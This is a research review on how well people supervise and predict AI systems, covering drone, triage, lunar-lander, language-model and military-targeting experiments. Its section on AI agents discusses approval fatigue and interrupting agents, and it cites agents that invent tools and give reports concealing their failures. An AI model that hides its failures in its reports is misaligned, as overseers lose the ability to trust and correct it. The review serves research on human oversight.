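In research on automated driving, takeover time is the time a driver needs to regain control. A drone experiment shows how much of this time can go into understanding the situation, even after an alarm has alerted the supervisor. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports how quickly and accurately 274 people supervised an autonomous delivery drone. The sample and task match those in *Don't blame me*, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment.

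Participants watched 40-second videos of drone flights. Ten seconds before the end of each video, a sound signaled that the drone was in trouble, and the display highlighted the relevant readings, such as a low battery or strong wind. The video then disappeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose from six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. If they chose nothing in that time, the researchers counted the decision as wrong.

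Participants took about four seconds to choose in the first situation and about three to three and a half later in the session. Including the ten-second warning, they had decided about 14 seconds after the first alarm, or about 13 with practice. The design fixed the warning at ten seconds, so some people may have known what to do sooner. Others may have needed longer than the limit allowed, and the averages can't show how much longer.

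Even with this preparation, many decisions were wrong. The results below are rough estimates from the published regression models for the groups in which the simulated AI had greyed out four, two or none of the six actions.

| Open actions | Right if clicking at random | Right in the first situation | Right by the ninth situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 62% |
| 4 | 25% | 46% | 60% |
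| 6 | 17% | 33% | 61% |

People with two open actions at first did no better than chance, partly because late answers counted as wrong. By the ninth situation, the number of open actions hardly mattered. The researchers had kept the right action open and added the wrong ones that people in an earlier study had picked most often, so the group with two actions had to choose between the right answer and the most common mistake. Greying out the other four actions, which few people would have chosen anyway, did not make the choice much easier.

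### When only one action is open

The group with a single open action did best by far, almost always saving the drone and deciding faster than everyone else. However, the AI never greyed out the right action in the nine scored situations, so the only open action was always the right one.

Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment could not reveal overreliance or show any benefit from the human check. The participant could only press the one available button or let the drone crash, so a system that pressed the button itself would have done at least as well. The high score therefore measures the AI's accuracy and people's willingness to click, not how well a person would supervise an AI that is sometimes wrong.

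Suppose the AI's preferred action were right in 90 of 100 situations. An operator who can select only that action saves at most 90 drones, and she can do nothing useful in the other ten, even if she sees what is wrong. If the software marked its preferred action but let her choose any of the six, she could save some of those ten, but she could also lose some of the 90 by overruling the AI when it was right. Her total could be above or below 90, depending on how well she could tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which is the $d'$ of the earlier examples.

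Restricting the choice would still make sense with an imperfect AI if operators were wrong more often than it was. People who could choose from all six actions eventually chose correctly about 61% of the time, so on this task an AI that was right in 80% of cases would save more drones if operators had no alternative to its choice. But an organisation that restricts the choice for this reason has decided to rely on the AI, so it can't also count the operator's click as a safeguard.

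No choice could have saved the drone in the tenth situation, so it does not show whether people would have caught a mistake by the AI. The researchers included this situation so that everyone would experience at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility.

On a seven-point scale, people with one open action felt less autonomous than those with two, four or six. They also found the work less meaningful than those with two or six did, and both gaps widened during the session. They found the task less demanding than people with four or six actions did. Motivation did not differ significantly, though Faas and colleagues note that about ten minutes of interaction is a short time for people to lose interest in a job.

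Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more correct decisions. Faas and colleagues take this as support for the theory that autonomy helps people perform. But performing well could easily have made people feel more autonomous. Participants learned after each decision whether the drone had crashed, and in some rounds they then rated statements such as whether they could prevent crashes independently. Those whose drone had just crashed had good reason to disagree with that statement.

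### Giving instructions beforehand

When events move too fast for a person to step in, they can still try to control the system by giving it instructions in advance. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, compared this arrangement with two others that keep the person involved. They ran the experiment in the Netherlands in February 2021, when people there feared hospitals would run out of beds for COVID-19 patients.

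The 21 participants, none of whom worked or studied in medicine, played a doctor who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home. There were three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Patients arrived quickly, and their condition could worsen while they waited, so hesitation had a cost. The researchers did not vary the pace. Everyone first did the task alone and then worked with a software agent in three ways, in random order:

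- **Advice:** the agent showed data about earlier patients and recommended a decision, and the participant decided.
- **Delegated tasks:** the participant assigned some patients to the agent and dealt with the others herself. The agent returned patients to her when it couldn't separate them clearly or had no suitable bed.
- **Autonomous triage:** the agent followed the participant's earlier instructions and decided on all 16 patients.

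In the autonomous arrangement, the participant was out of the loop during triage, rather than on the loop as defined here, because she could not veto anything once the patients began to arrive. She had influenced the agent only by answering questions beforehand about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed.

The agent used a formula and not a trained model:

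$$\text{triage score} = \text{severity} + \frac{\text{sum of five priority ratings}}{5}$$

Severity is 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The priority ratings for fitness and the four social factors each lie between −1 and 1. Patients who score 3 or more go to intensive care, those who score at least 2 but less than 3 get a ward bed, and those who score lower go home. If no bed of the right kind is free, the patient gets the next lower level of care.

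In an example from the paper, a participant wants to favour older people, women, married people and care workers. An unmarried 28-year-old male librarian arrives with moderate symptoms and low fitness. His ratings add up to −4, so his score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and he goes home. If the four social factors had no weight, his low fitness alone would give him a score of 1.9, and he would still go home. Any negative total, however small, moves a patient with moderate or severe symptoms down one level of care. This is hard to see from the formula, and a participant who answers a few general questions about priority can hardly foresee it.

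An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience judged which decisions complied with the triage guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants delegated some patients, and second highest when they received advice. Participants working alone had the lowest compliance, and autonomous triage did not do significantly better. More simulated patients also survived with advice or delegated tasks than in the other two arrangements.

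People's ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly between the arrangements, and neither did their contentment with the decisions. When the agent decided everything, they found the task less believable, liked it less, and felt less moral strain. According to the paper's abstract, people could exercise more control with advice or delegated tasks. That conclusion depends on compliance with the guidelines, since the ratings of control don't establish it.

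The study had only 21 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference in felt control. If the ratings are right, though, evaluating oversight with a questionnaire is risky, because participants reported a good overview and not too much time pressure while their teams complied with the guidelines in only 54% of decisions overall. The shortage of beds partly explains that low figure, since it sometimes made compliance impossible.

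Because the participant had no part in the agent's decisions after the start, the agent's poor result mainly reflects its formula and does not show that autonomous triage needs a person to step in. The formula dealt with one patient at a time and could not hold a bed back. Participants often looked ahead, and some sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone who might need it more. The experiment did not test a better agent, which might have beaten all three other arrangements, or give a person a veto over the poor one, which might have improved its result.

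The nurse also judged each patient without knowing how many beds were left, so a participant who deliberately kept a bed free would have seemed to break the guidelines, even if doing so saved a life later.

The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions reflected participants' moral values, but the average scores were close to zero in every arrangement. Even the autonomous agent, which applied those values by formula, scored −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their short questions did not reveal what people valued. The scoring may also have been at fault, because it recorded a violation when a patient from a favoured group went home with mild symptoms, even though he needed no bed.

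### Approving an AI agent's steps or interrupting it

People who supervise AI agents that write code or use a computer face the difficulties of both the drone operator and the pilot. These agents carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending data. A user is in the loop if she has to approve each step, and on the loop if she lets the agent work and interrupts when she sees something wrong.

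Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make both jobs too hard. Their position paper reports no new experiment but draws on experiments from other fields, studies of developers, and users' own accounts. These sources differ in how much they can show about supervising agents.

They object to approving each step because of approval fatigue, in which users who see one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is plausible. If an agent asks for permission 200 times in an hour, a user who spends 20 seconds on each request needs 67 minutes. If she spends three seconds, she needs only ten minutes and has time for her own work, but she can't check much. She also becomes the slowest part of the system, and every careful look delays a result she wants.

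A user can avoid the requests by watching the agent and interrupting it, but the agent may produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Some of its errors are also hard to recognise. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools that don't exist, use real tools with the wrong settings or give reports that conceal failures. A user who asked an agent to repair one program may not think to check whether it also deleted a file, just as the pilots did not expect everything their flight computer did.

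Developers cope by using shortcuts. According to work by Dhanorkar and colleagues that the paper cites, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. Both shortcuts save time and are often good enough, but the first fails when the agent departs from its plan, and the second fails when the tests don't cover the part it broke. Observations like these show how people supervise agents, but not whether the same developers would have caught more mistakes under another arrangement.

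Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary can be safer than approving every step. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, four of which would do damage. One user approves every step and, tired of the requests, stops only one of the four. Another lets the agent run and looks closely at the 20 steps that delete files, send data or spend money. If three of the harmful steps are among those 20 and she interrupts two of them in time, she stops twice as many harmful steps with a tenth of the checks.

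The second user needs enough time to interrupt. If deleting a file takes a tenth of a second, she can see that it is a mistake and still be too late. Even after ten seconds of preparation, the drone supervisors needed three or four seconds to pick an action. Interrupting can work when an agent spends an hour on a bad approach, but a person can stop an instant, irreversible step only if it requires approval first.

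Logs from real use could show how often people approve, refuse and interrupt, but on their own they can't show which arrangement catches more errors. Users often choose the arrangement themselves, and those who let an agent run freely may be more experienced or may give it safer tasks. An approval also looks the same whether the user studied the step or clicked without reading it. An experiment avoids the first problem by assigning people to an arrangement at random, and the second by giving everyone an agent whose harmful steps the researchers know.

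Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the results of poor oversight. Developers commonly train the language models behind these agents with human feedback, and can train them further on people's interactions with the agents. If a tired user approves a harmful step and a developer later treats that approval as evidence that the step was good, the next version of the agent may take such steps more often.

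## Predicting whether an AI pilot or a human pilot will succeed

A supervisor needs several seconds to react, so she usually has to step in before anything has visibly gone wrong. She has to predict whether the flight will fail if she leaves it alone.

Predictability is how often an observer correctly predicts whether an agent will succeed or fail. It limits how much any veto can help, because a supervisor has to recognize a failing flight while there is still time to act. A larger veto button or a stricter duty to watch won't help a supervisor who can't do that.

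Nobody has settled how predictable an AI must be before a person can supervise it. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) proposes human predictability as the benchmark. If an AI's failures are harder to foresee than a person's, supervising the AI will be harder than supervising a person, which organisations already do. The benchmark is only relative, though, and people may not supervise each other very well.

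### The lunar-landing experiment

In June 2022, Kandul and colleagues had 119 students (average age 24.6) play a computer game called lunar lander in a Zurich laboratory. The player fires a spaceship's main and side engines to land it between two flags before time runs out. Each participant played 30 practice rounds and saw each result. Only 10.5% of these rounds ended in a successful landing, and most participants never managed one.

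Participants then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a trained human operator, in two separate blocks. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through the flight, and participants guessed whether the landing would succeed. They didn't find out whether they were right. At the end, the researchers drew one landing from each block and paid 8 Swiss francs for a correct guess.

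The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. It had developed an odd way of landing, tending to steer the spaceship outside the flags and then slide it along the ground to the middle. Humans often try to steady the ship above the middle before bringing it down.

Some participants saw on the screen throughout whether the AI or the human was flying, and the others did not know.

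| Identity of the pilot | Pilot | Successes predicted correctly | Failures predicted correctly | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | AI | 61.6% | 54.2% | 58.6% |
| Shown | Human | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Hidden | AI | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| Hidden | Human | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

(The last column is a calculation from the two before it, given that 60% of the recorded landings succeeded.)

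Participants predicted the human pilot's success more accurately than the AI's in all four comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. Showing participants whether the pilot was a human or an AI made no significant difference, so prejudice against machines can't explain the result. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy to the AI flying differently from a human. Christen and colleagues, who describe the same experiment, add that participants took longer to make predictions about the AI.

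### What the predictions would be worth to a supervisor

Kandul and colleagues point out that participants did better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They mention in a footnote that always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time. With the AI's identity shown, participants scored 58.6%, so they would have done at least as well by always guessing "success" without watching. With the human pilot, they beat that 60% by about 8 percentage points.

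The participants could tell the AI's good flights from its bad ones a little, but they predicted failure too often to benefit from this. They predicted failure for about 45% of the AI's landings, and someone who did so for the same share at random would have been right only 51% of the time.

The published figures also allow a calculation that Kandul and colleagues do not make. Suppose a supervisor knows whether the pilot is an AI or a human, and steps in whenever she predicts a failure. Without her, 12 out of 20 landings would succeed and 8 would fail.

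| In 20 landings | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Failures missed | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Needless interventions | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| All interventions | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The supervisor intervenes equally often for both pilots, but more than half of her interventions with the AI are unnecessary. Her $d'$, which measures how well she tells success from failure, is about 0.4 for the AI and 0.9 for the human.

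Whether a supervisor should act on these predictions depends on how bad a crash is compared with a needless intervention. If stepping in always prevents the crash and all needless interventions are equally bad, then with the AI pilot, acting on the predictions is better than treating every flight the same only when a crash is between about 1.1 and 2 times as bad as a needless intervention. Below that range, the supervisor would do better to leave every flight alone, and above it, to interrupt every flight. With the human pilot, the range is wider, from about 0.7 to 3.1.

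A real crash usually does far more harm than an aborted landing, but real pilots also fail far less often. If only 10 flights in 1,000 were going to fail and the supervisor's accuracy stayed the same, she would catch 5 of the AI's failures and interrupt 380 good flights. With the human pilot, she would catch 7 failures and interrupt about 300 good flights. Her employer would probably tell her to step in less often, and she would then miss more failures. Her accuracy might change, however. Kandul and colleagues expect supervisors of a reliable AI to concentrate on finding its rare mistakes, but their experiment did not test this.

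### How well people judged their own predictions

After the two blocks, participants estimated how many of their 20 predictions about each pilot were right, and earned a small bonus if their estimate was within one of the correct number. They thought they had done equally well with both pilots. The published regression implies an average estimate of about 61% for each, which is close to their actual accuracy for the AI but too low for the human.

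So participants failed to notice that they were better at predicting the human than the AI, although they did not greatly overrate their ability to predict the AI. Missing this difference still matters to an organisation that asks its supervisors whether they need help, because the supervisors would report no special difficulty with the AI.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire to measure perceived predictability, which it defines as how far users feel able to predict a system's behaviour. That feeling can differ from their actual ability. In the lunar-landing experiment, people felt equally able to predict two pilots whose real predictability differed by almost 10 percentage points. To find out whether people can foresee failures, researchers have to ask for predictions and check them.

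Participants who landed more often in practice were more confident, but their predictions were no more accurate. Those with a practice success rate 10 percentage points higher gave estimates about 2 points higher. Kandul and colleagues conclude that getting better at a task may not make people better at predicting whether others will succeed at it, and may make them overconfident.

That is a reasonable warning, but most of the participants had never landed the spaceship. The study compared beginners with slightly better beginners, so it can't show what a professional with a thousand hours of experience would foresee. The researchers also did not assign anyone to extra training, so the more successful players may have differed in other ways, such as being more confident to begin with.

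### How far the result reaches

The experiment had 119 observers but apparently only one AI pilot and one human pilot. More observers would make the estimate for those two pilots more precise, but they wouldn't show that AIs in general are harder to predict than humans in general. With a different network or a different person, the two might fly more alike. To support a general claim, a researcher would need to record several networks and several people, and treat the pilots as a sample in the analysis, as well as the observers.

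The practice rounds may also have made the human pilot easier to predict. Participants spent 30 rounds trying to land, probably in the way humans usually do, and so learned what it looks like when such a landing goes wrong. They had no similar experience of the AI's usual approach, which is to slide in from the side, so they might mistake a ship outside the flags halfway through the flight for one that was going to fail.

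If unfamiliarity was the problem, feedback might solve it. A supervisor who watches the same AI every day could learn which slides succeed by seeing how its flights end. The participants never learned this, so their results may describe new supervisors better than experienced ones. A follow-up could show participants the ending after each prediction and test whether the gap closes.

Kandul and colleagues also deliberately made the two pilots equally successful. Otherwise, participants could have scored well on the better pilot by always guessing success. But trained networks tend to be much better at this game than people. If an AI crashed in 5 flights out of 100 and a human in 40, a supervisor who prevented 65.9% of the human's crashes and none of the AI's would still leave the human with about 14 crashes to the AI's 5. Kandul and colleagues say that their findings don't imply that humans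 should replace AI, and that any loss of predictability has to be weighed against better performance.

Time pressure was weak. The recordings stopped early, but the researchers describe no deadline for the guess. Unlike a real supervisor, participants also couldn't wait for more evidence. Since the recordings stopped at random points, the data might show how quickly accuracy improves during a flight, but the paper gives only one overall accuracy figure for each pilot. A supervisor needs to know how accurate predictions are at the last moment when she can still step in.

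### Other AI systems that people predict badly

People can sometimes predict machines well. Kandul and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were good at predicting how an AI would classify images. They contrast it with *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019), in which people were much worse at predicting an AI's behaviour in a real-time strategy game. The game is a more complex setting, and people had to predict particular actions, which is harder than predicting whether a landing will succeed.

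Language models pose a different problem, because they can answer a hard question and fail an easy one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Carlini in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed. It also cites evidence that people's predictions become less reliable as AI systems become more capable.

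One explanation is that people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and was about as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one.

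In one experiment, 911 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem and 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person would. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The human failure rate was useless for predicting ChatGPT's success, but participants still relied on it, though less than they did for the person. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one, which would make sense for a person.

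Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether feedback would correct this. They chose easy problems, which people got right 78% of the time, and hard ones, which people got right 23% of the time. The AI got 66% of each type right. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or the AI and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. The best plan was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones.

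| Final choice | AI with a name and a human manner | AI presented as a black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Best plan | 55% | 73% |

Even after 60 rounds, many participants concluded that an agent that was better at hard problems must also be better at easy ones. Making the AI seem less human reduced this mistake, but the two groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain (p = 0.046 for the best plan). The experiment suggests that feedback alone might not make the lunar-landing AI as predictable as the human. But participants in the lunar-landing task would have to learn one unfamiliar style, which may be easier than giving up a general belief about difficulty.

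In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes made by a parenting chatbot. All the answers shown were useless, but some were on the right subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were about something unrelated, such as baby food. Parents who saw the unrelated answers lost more confidence in the chatbot, and 39% of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the other parents. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so a supervisor who judges an AI by how silly its mistakes look could reject a useful one.

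*Effects of generative AI errors on user reliance across task difficulty* (2026) reports a newer, contrary result. Its 577 participants used an AI that drew diagrams and made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. They used it less when they saw more mistakes, but mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. The experiment measured use, not predictions, so participants may have expected the AI to do worse on hard diagrams and still used it. The result does make it less likely that mistakes on easy problems reduce reliance more than mistakes on hard ones in every task.

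### Generalising from one answer or from oneself

A supervisor usually sees an AI handle some cases and has to infer how it will handle others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 such inferences from online participants. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard tests in subjects from law to arithmetic.

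For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, their inferences were often sensible but wrong for the model. For instance, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions players had swapped in a football match. This made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models by how well people's expectations fitted them. If users give a model any question they think it has more than a 50% chance of answering correctly, GPT-4 fits best, with a score of 0.569. If they require 99% confidence because mistakes are serious, GPT-4 fits worst, with 0.379. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence. One likely reason is that a better model answers the first question correctly more often, which raises people's expectations for the second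 even when the model will get it wrong.

The result at 99% is weak, however. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and another language model, which Vafa and colleagues had trained on the survey, estimated people's expectations. At this setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and a score near 0.38 means that people gave every model roughly a 60% chance of answering them correctly. People's high confidence in the models on these questions is more worrying than the small differences between models.

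*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) directly compares how well people predict a more recent AI's choices with how well they predict other people's. In January 2025, 300 online participants in the United States made economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or give away. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average for a human user, with a bonus for coming close. In September 2025, 300 new participants predicted other people's average choices instead and were substantially more accurate.

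In every problem, the average prediction for the AI was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also expected the AI to choose much as they had, and those who had used AI more were no more accurate. Participants were predicting preferences, which have no right answers, and were under no time pressure. The two groups also took part eight months apart. Still, the gap between predicting an AI and predicting people appears here in a task very different from landing a spaceship, so the strange landing style is less likely to be the whole explanation.

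He and colleagues use a model to show that such misperceptions can make a better AI harmful. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and her ideal choice. If she always makes the same default choice, her average loss is 1. An AI's choices are always off by 2.1, but she thinks they are off by only half that, so she expects a loss of about 1.1 and doesn't use it. Then the AI improves and is off by only 1.9. She now expects a loss of about 0.9, and lets the AI choose whenever she would rather accept that loss than work out the choice herself. Her actual loss on those choices is about 3.6, so she was better off with the worse AI, which she didn't use.

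### Predicting an autopilot

In *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors*, Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell (2021) asked ten volunteers to predict when a simulated autopilot would change lanes. The autopilot was a conventional controller, not a trained model. Five volunteers first watched a three-minute video of it driving, and the other five watched a video in which it only announced what it would do and what might happen as a result. All ten then made predictions for eight five-second scenes.

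The group that had seen the announcements had a lower average timing error (0.67 against 1.09) but was also less confident (0.55 against 0.78). Shen and colleagues weighted each error by the volunteer's confidence in that prediction, so unless they corrected for overall confidence, a less confident group would score lower even with the same errors. Dividing each group's error by its confidence gives about 1.2 and 1.4, a much smaller difference. The experiment had only five people in each group, so it is more useful as a way to measure predictions of timing than as evidence that previews help.

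The lunar-landing experiment did not capture how timing matters to a supervisor. She may know that a car will change lanes but still brake too late because she expected the lane change two seconds later.

### Recognising an AI is a different skill

In some experiments, people judge whether an AI or a human is in control, which is a different task from predicting whether the pilot will succeed. A supervisor might recognise the lunar-landing AI by its slide along the ground but not know whether it will stop between the flags. She might also foresee a crash without knowing who is flying. In Kandul and colleagues' experiment, participants who knew the pilot's identity did not predict success significantly better than those who didn't.

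In *Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace* (Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues, 2023), 26 certified pilots landed a simulated aircraft while a second aircraft approached the same runway. A human, a new algorithm or a simpler algorithm flew the second aircraft. Afterwards, 18 of the 26 pilots thought the new algorithm was human, but only 12 thought the human was, and 12 thought the simpler algorithm was. The pilots rated the human and the new algorithm similarly for safety, a score that combined how predictable and how comfortable the other aircraft's behaviour seemed.

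Those ratings measure how predictable the algorithm felt to experienced pilots, who never had to predict what it would do next. Pilots who rated the new algorithm as more predictable were also more likely to think it was human. Being predictable may therefore make an AI seem human, but its failures may still be hard to foresee.

In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), 69 passengers rode through Guangzhou in the back of a self-driving car, with a curtain hiding the front seats. After each of three stretches of road, they said whether a human or an AI had been driving, or that they weren't sure. On a scale from 0 (AI) to 1 (human), their answers averaged about 0.33 when the AI drove and 0.46 when the human did. Li and colleagues conclude that passengers detected the AI, since only the average for the AI was significantly below the midpoint of 0.5. But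 passengers in a self-driving car may tend to answer "AI" whoever is driving, so the 0.13 difference better measures how well they could tell the two drivers apart. A third of the passengers worked for the company that made the car, and may have known how it drives.

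## Decisions on the use of force, and trained personnel as participants

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers with no training for the decisions they made. An army that wants humans to check an AI's choice of targets needs to know whether these results hold for soldiers, and whether people treat advice differently when following it may kill someone. Researchers have studied both questions with simulated strikes that put the participant in the loop.

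### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 undergraduates play a drone operator who must kill enemies and spare civilians. On each of 12 flights, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

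To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

The robot did not process the photographs. It disagreed with the participant on half of the flights, regardless of whether the participant was right. It had introduced itself as a partner that could make mistakes. A second experiment ran the task online with 423 adults in the United States and three robots that differed in how human they seemed.

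| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First identification right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision to kill reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

(A reversed decision to kill means firing after first seeing civilians, or holding fire after first seeing enemies.)

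When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, so its advice reduced accuracy only on the half of the flights where it disagreed. Over all 12 flights, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% among the students and from 65% to about 53% online, so participants would have done better to ignore the robot. Its appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 68% of their identifications when the most humanlike robot disagreed and 65% when the least humanlike one did.

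The students' figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed, so they had some sense of when they were right. The online figures are less consistent with each other. If participants had reversed 67.3% of both their right and their wrong answers, their accuracy would have fallen to about 45%, which would already be a large loss. The published 41.3% implies that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the paper's statistical model shows the opposite.

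Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. An unsure participant would have found that hard, because someone who thinks she is guessing should expect even a perfect adviser to disagree with her half the time, and nobody learned which answers were right. Participants who reversed their answers had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, it made sense to follow the robot, but it was a mistake to believe this of a robot with no track record.

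The photographs appeared only briefly, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer, and the researchers did not vary either time.

### Cadets and civilians on the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of military and civilian participants. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy for future officers, did a task that 9,000 adults in nine countries had done in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

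Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice trials without time pressure and then ten trials with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most trials, they made an initial identification, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice and randomised whether it was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

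Kahn and colleagues counted switching to wrong AI advice as automation bias, and failing to switch to right AI advice as algorithm aversion. They included only the five easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
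| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms. The evidence doesn't support the second conclusion, because the count of aversion seems to include trials where the cadet didn't reject the AI's advice. The number of trials in the table is about the number expected for *all* easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the first answer. If half of the advice was right, the cadets received right advice in about 258 trials and kept their first answer in 229 of them. Even if they had guessed every first answer, right advice would have contradicted them only about 129 times. In many of the 229 trials, the cadet and the AI must therefore have agreed from the start.

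The automation bias figures are sounder, because people can switch to wrong advice only if they first disagreed with it. The table gives these figures as shares of all trials. As shares of the trials with wrong advice, they are about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, close to what the researchers' statistical model predicts. These rates may still understate the gap between the groups, because wrong advice contradicts only people who were right at first, and the cadets were probably right more often. If both groups were as accurate as they had been in practice, the public gave up about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 10%.

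The comparison with the human analyst is a better test of algorithm aversion, and neither group showed any. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with the AI and 6.1% with the human, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. (The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, but on both counts cadets switched much less than the public.)

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not help anyone here because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

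The experiment can't separate any effect of time pressure on either group from the effects of difficulty and practice, because the harder trials came last and hid more of the aircraft.

### Four seconds to decide on an attack

An experiment at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels did vary the time allowed for decisions. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, a conference paper, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers act as drone operators and decide whether to attack groups of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which an attack would probably harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops.

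Participants had 15 seconds per decision in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the others, with and without AI recommendations. They saw the scenario's details before the recommendation but did not record an initial answer. After each decision, they saw its outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Condition | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
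| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. Participants still felt largely responsible when they had an AI and four seconds to decide. Salatino and colleagues had expected the AI to make participants feel less responsible, partly because of their earlier experiment with cadets, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*.

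Salatino and colleagues had also predicted that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI, but their paper doesn't report how often participants followed the AI's advice. It reports only that they attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified cases, 1.8% of the clearly wrong ones and 60.3% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues treat the lower responsibility ratings as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible for a decision they made entirely by themselves, so the ratings can't show whether participants relied more on the AI.

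The analysis of attacks also seems to have left out some participants, since its degrees of freedom imply about 28, compared with 34 in the analysis of responsibility. When time ran out, the next trial began, and the paper does not report how often that happened. The missing participants may be those who couldn't keep up with the four-second limit.

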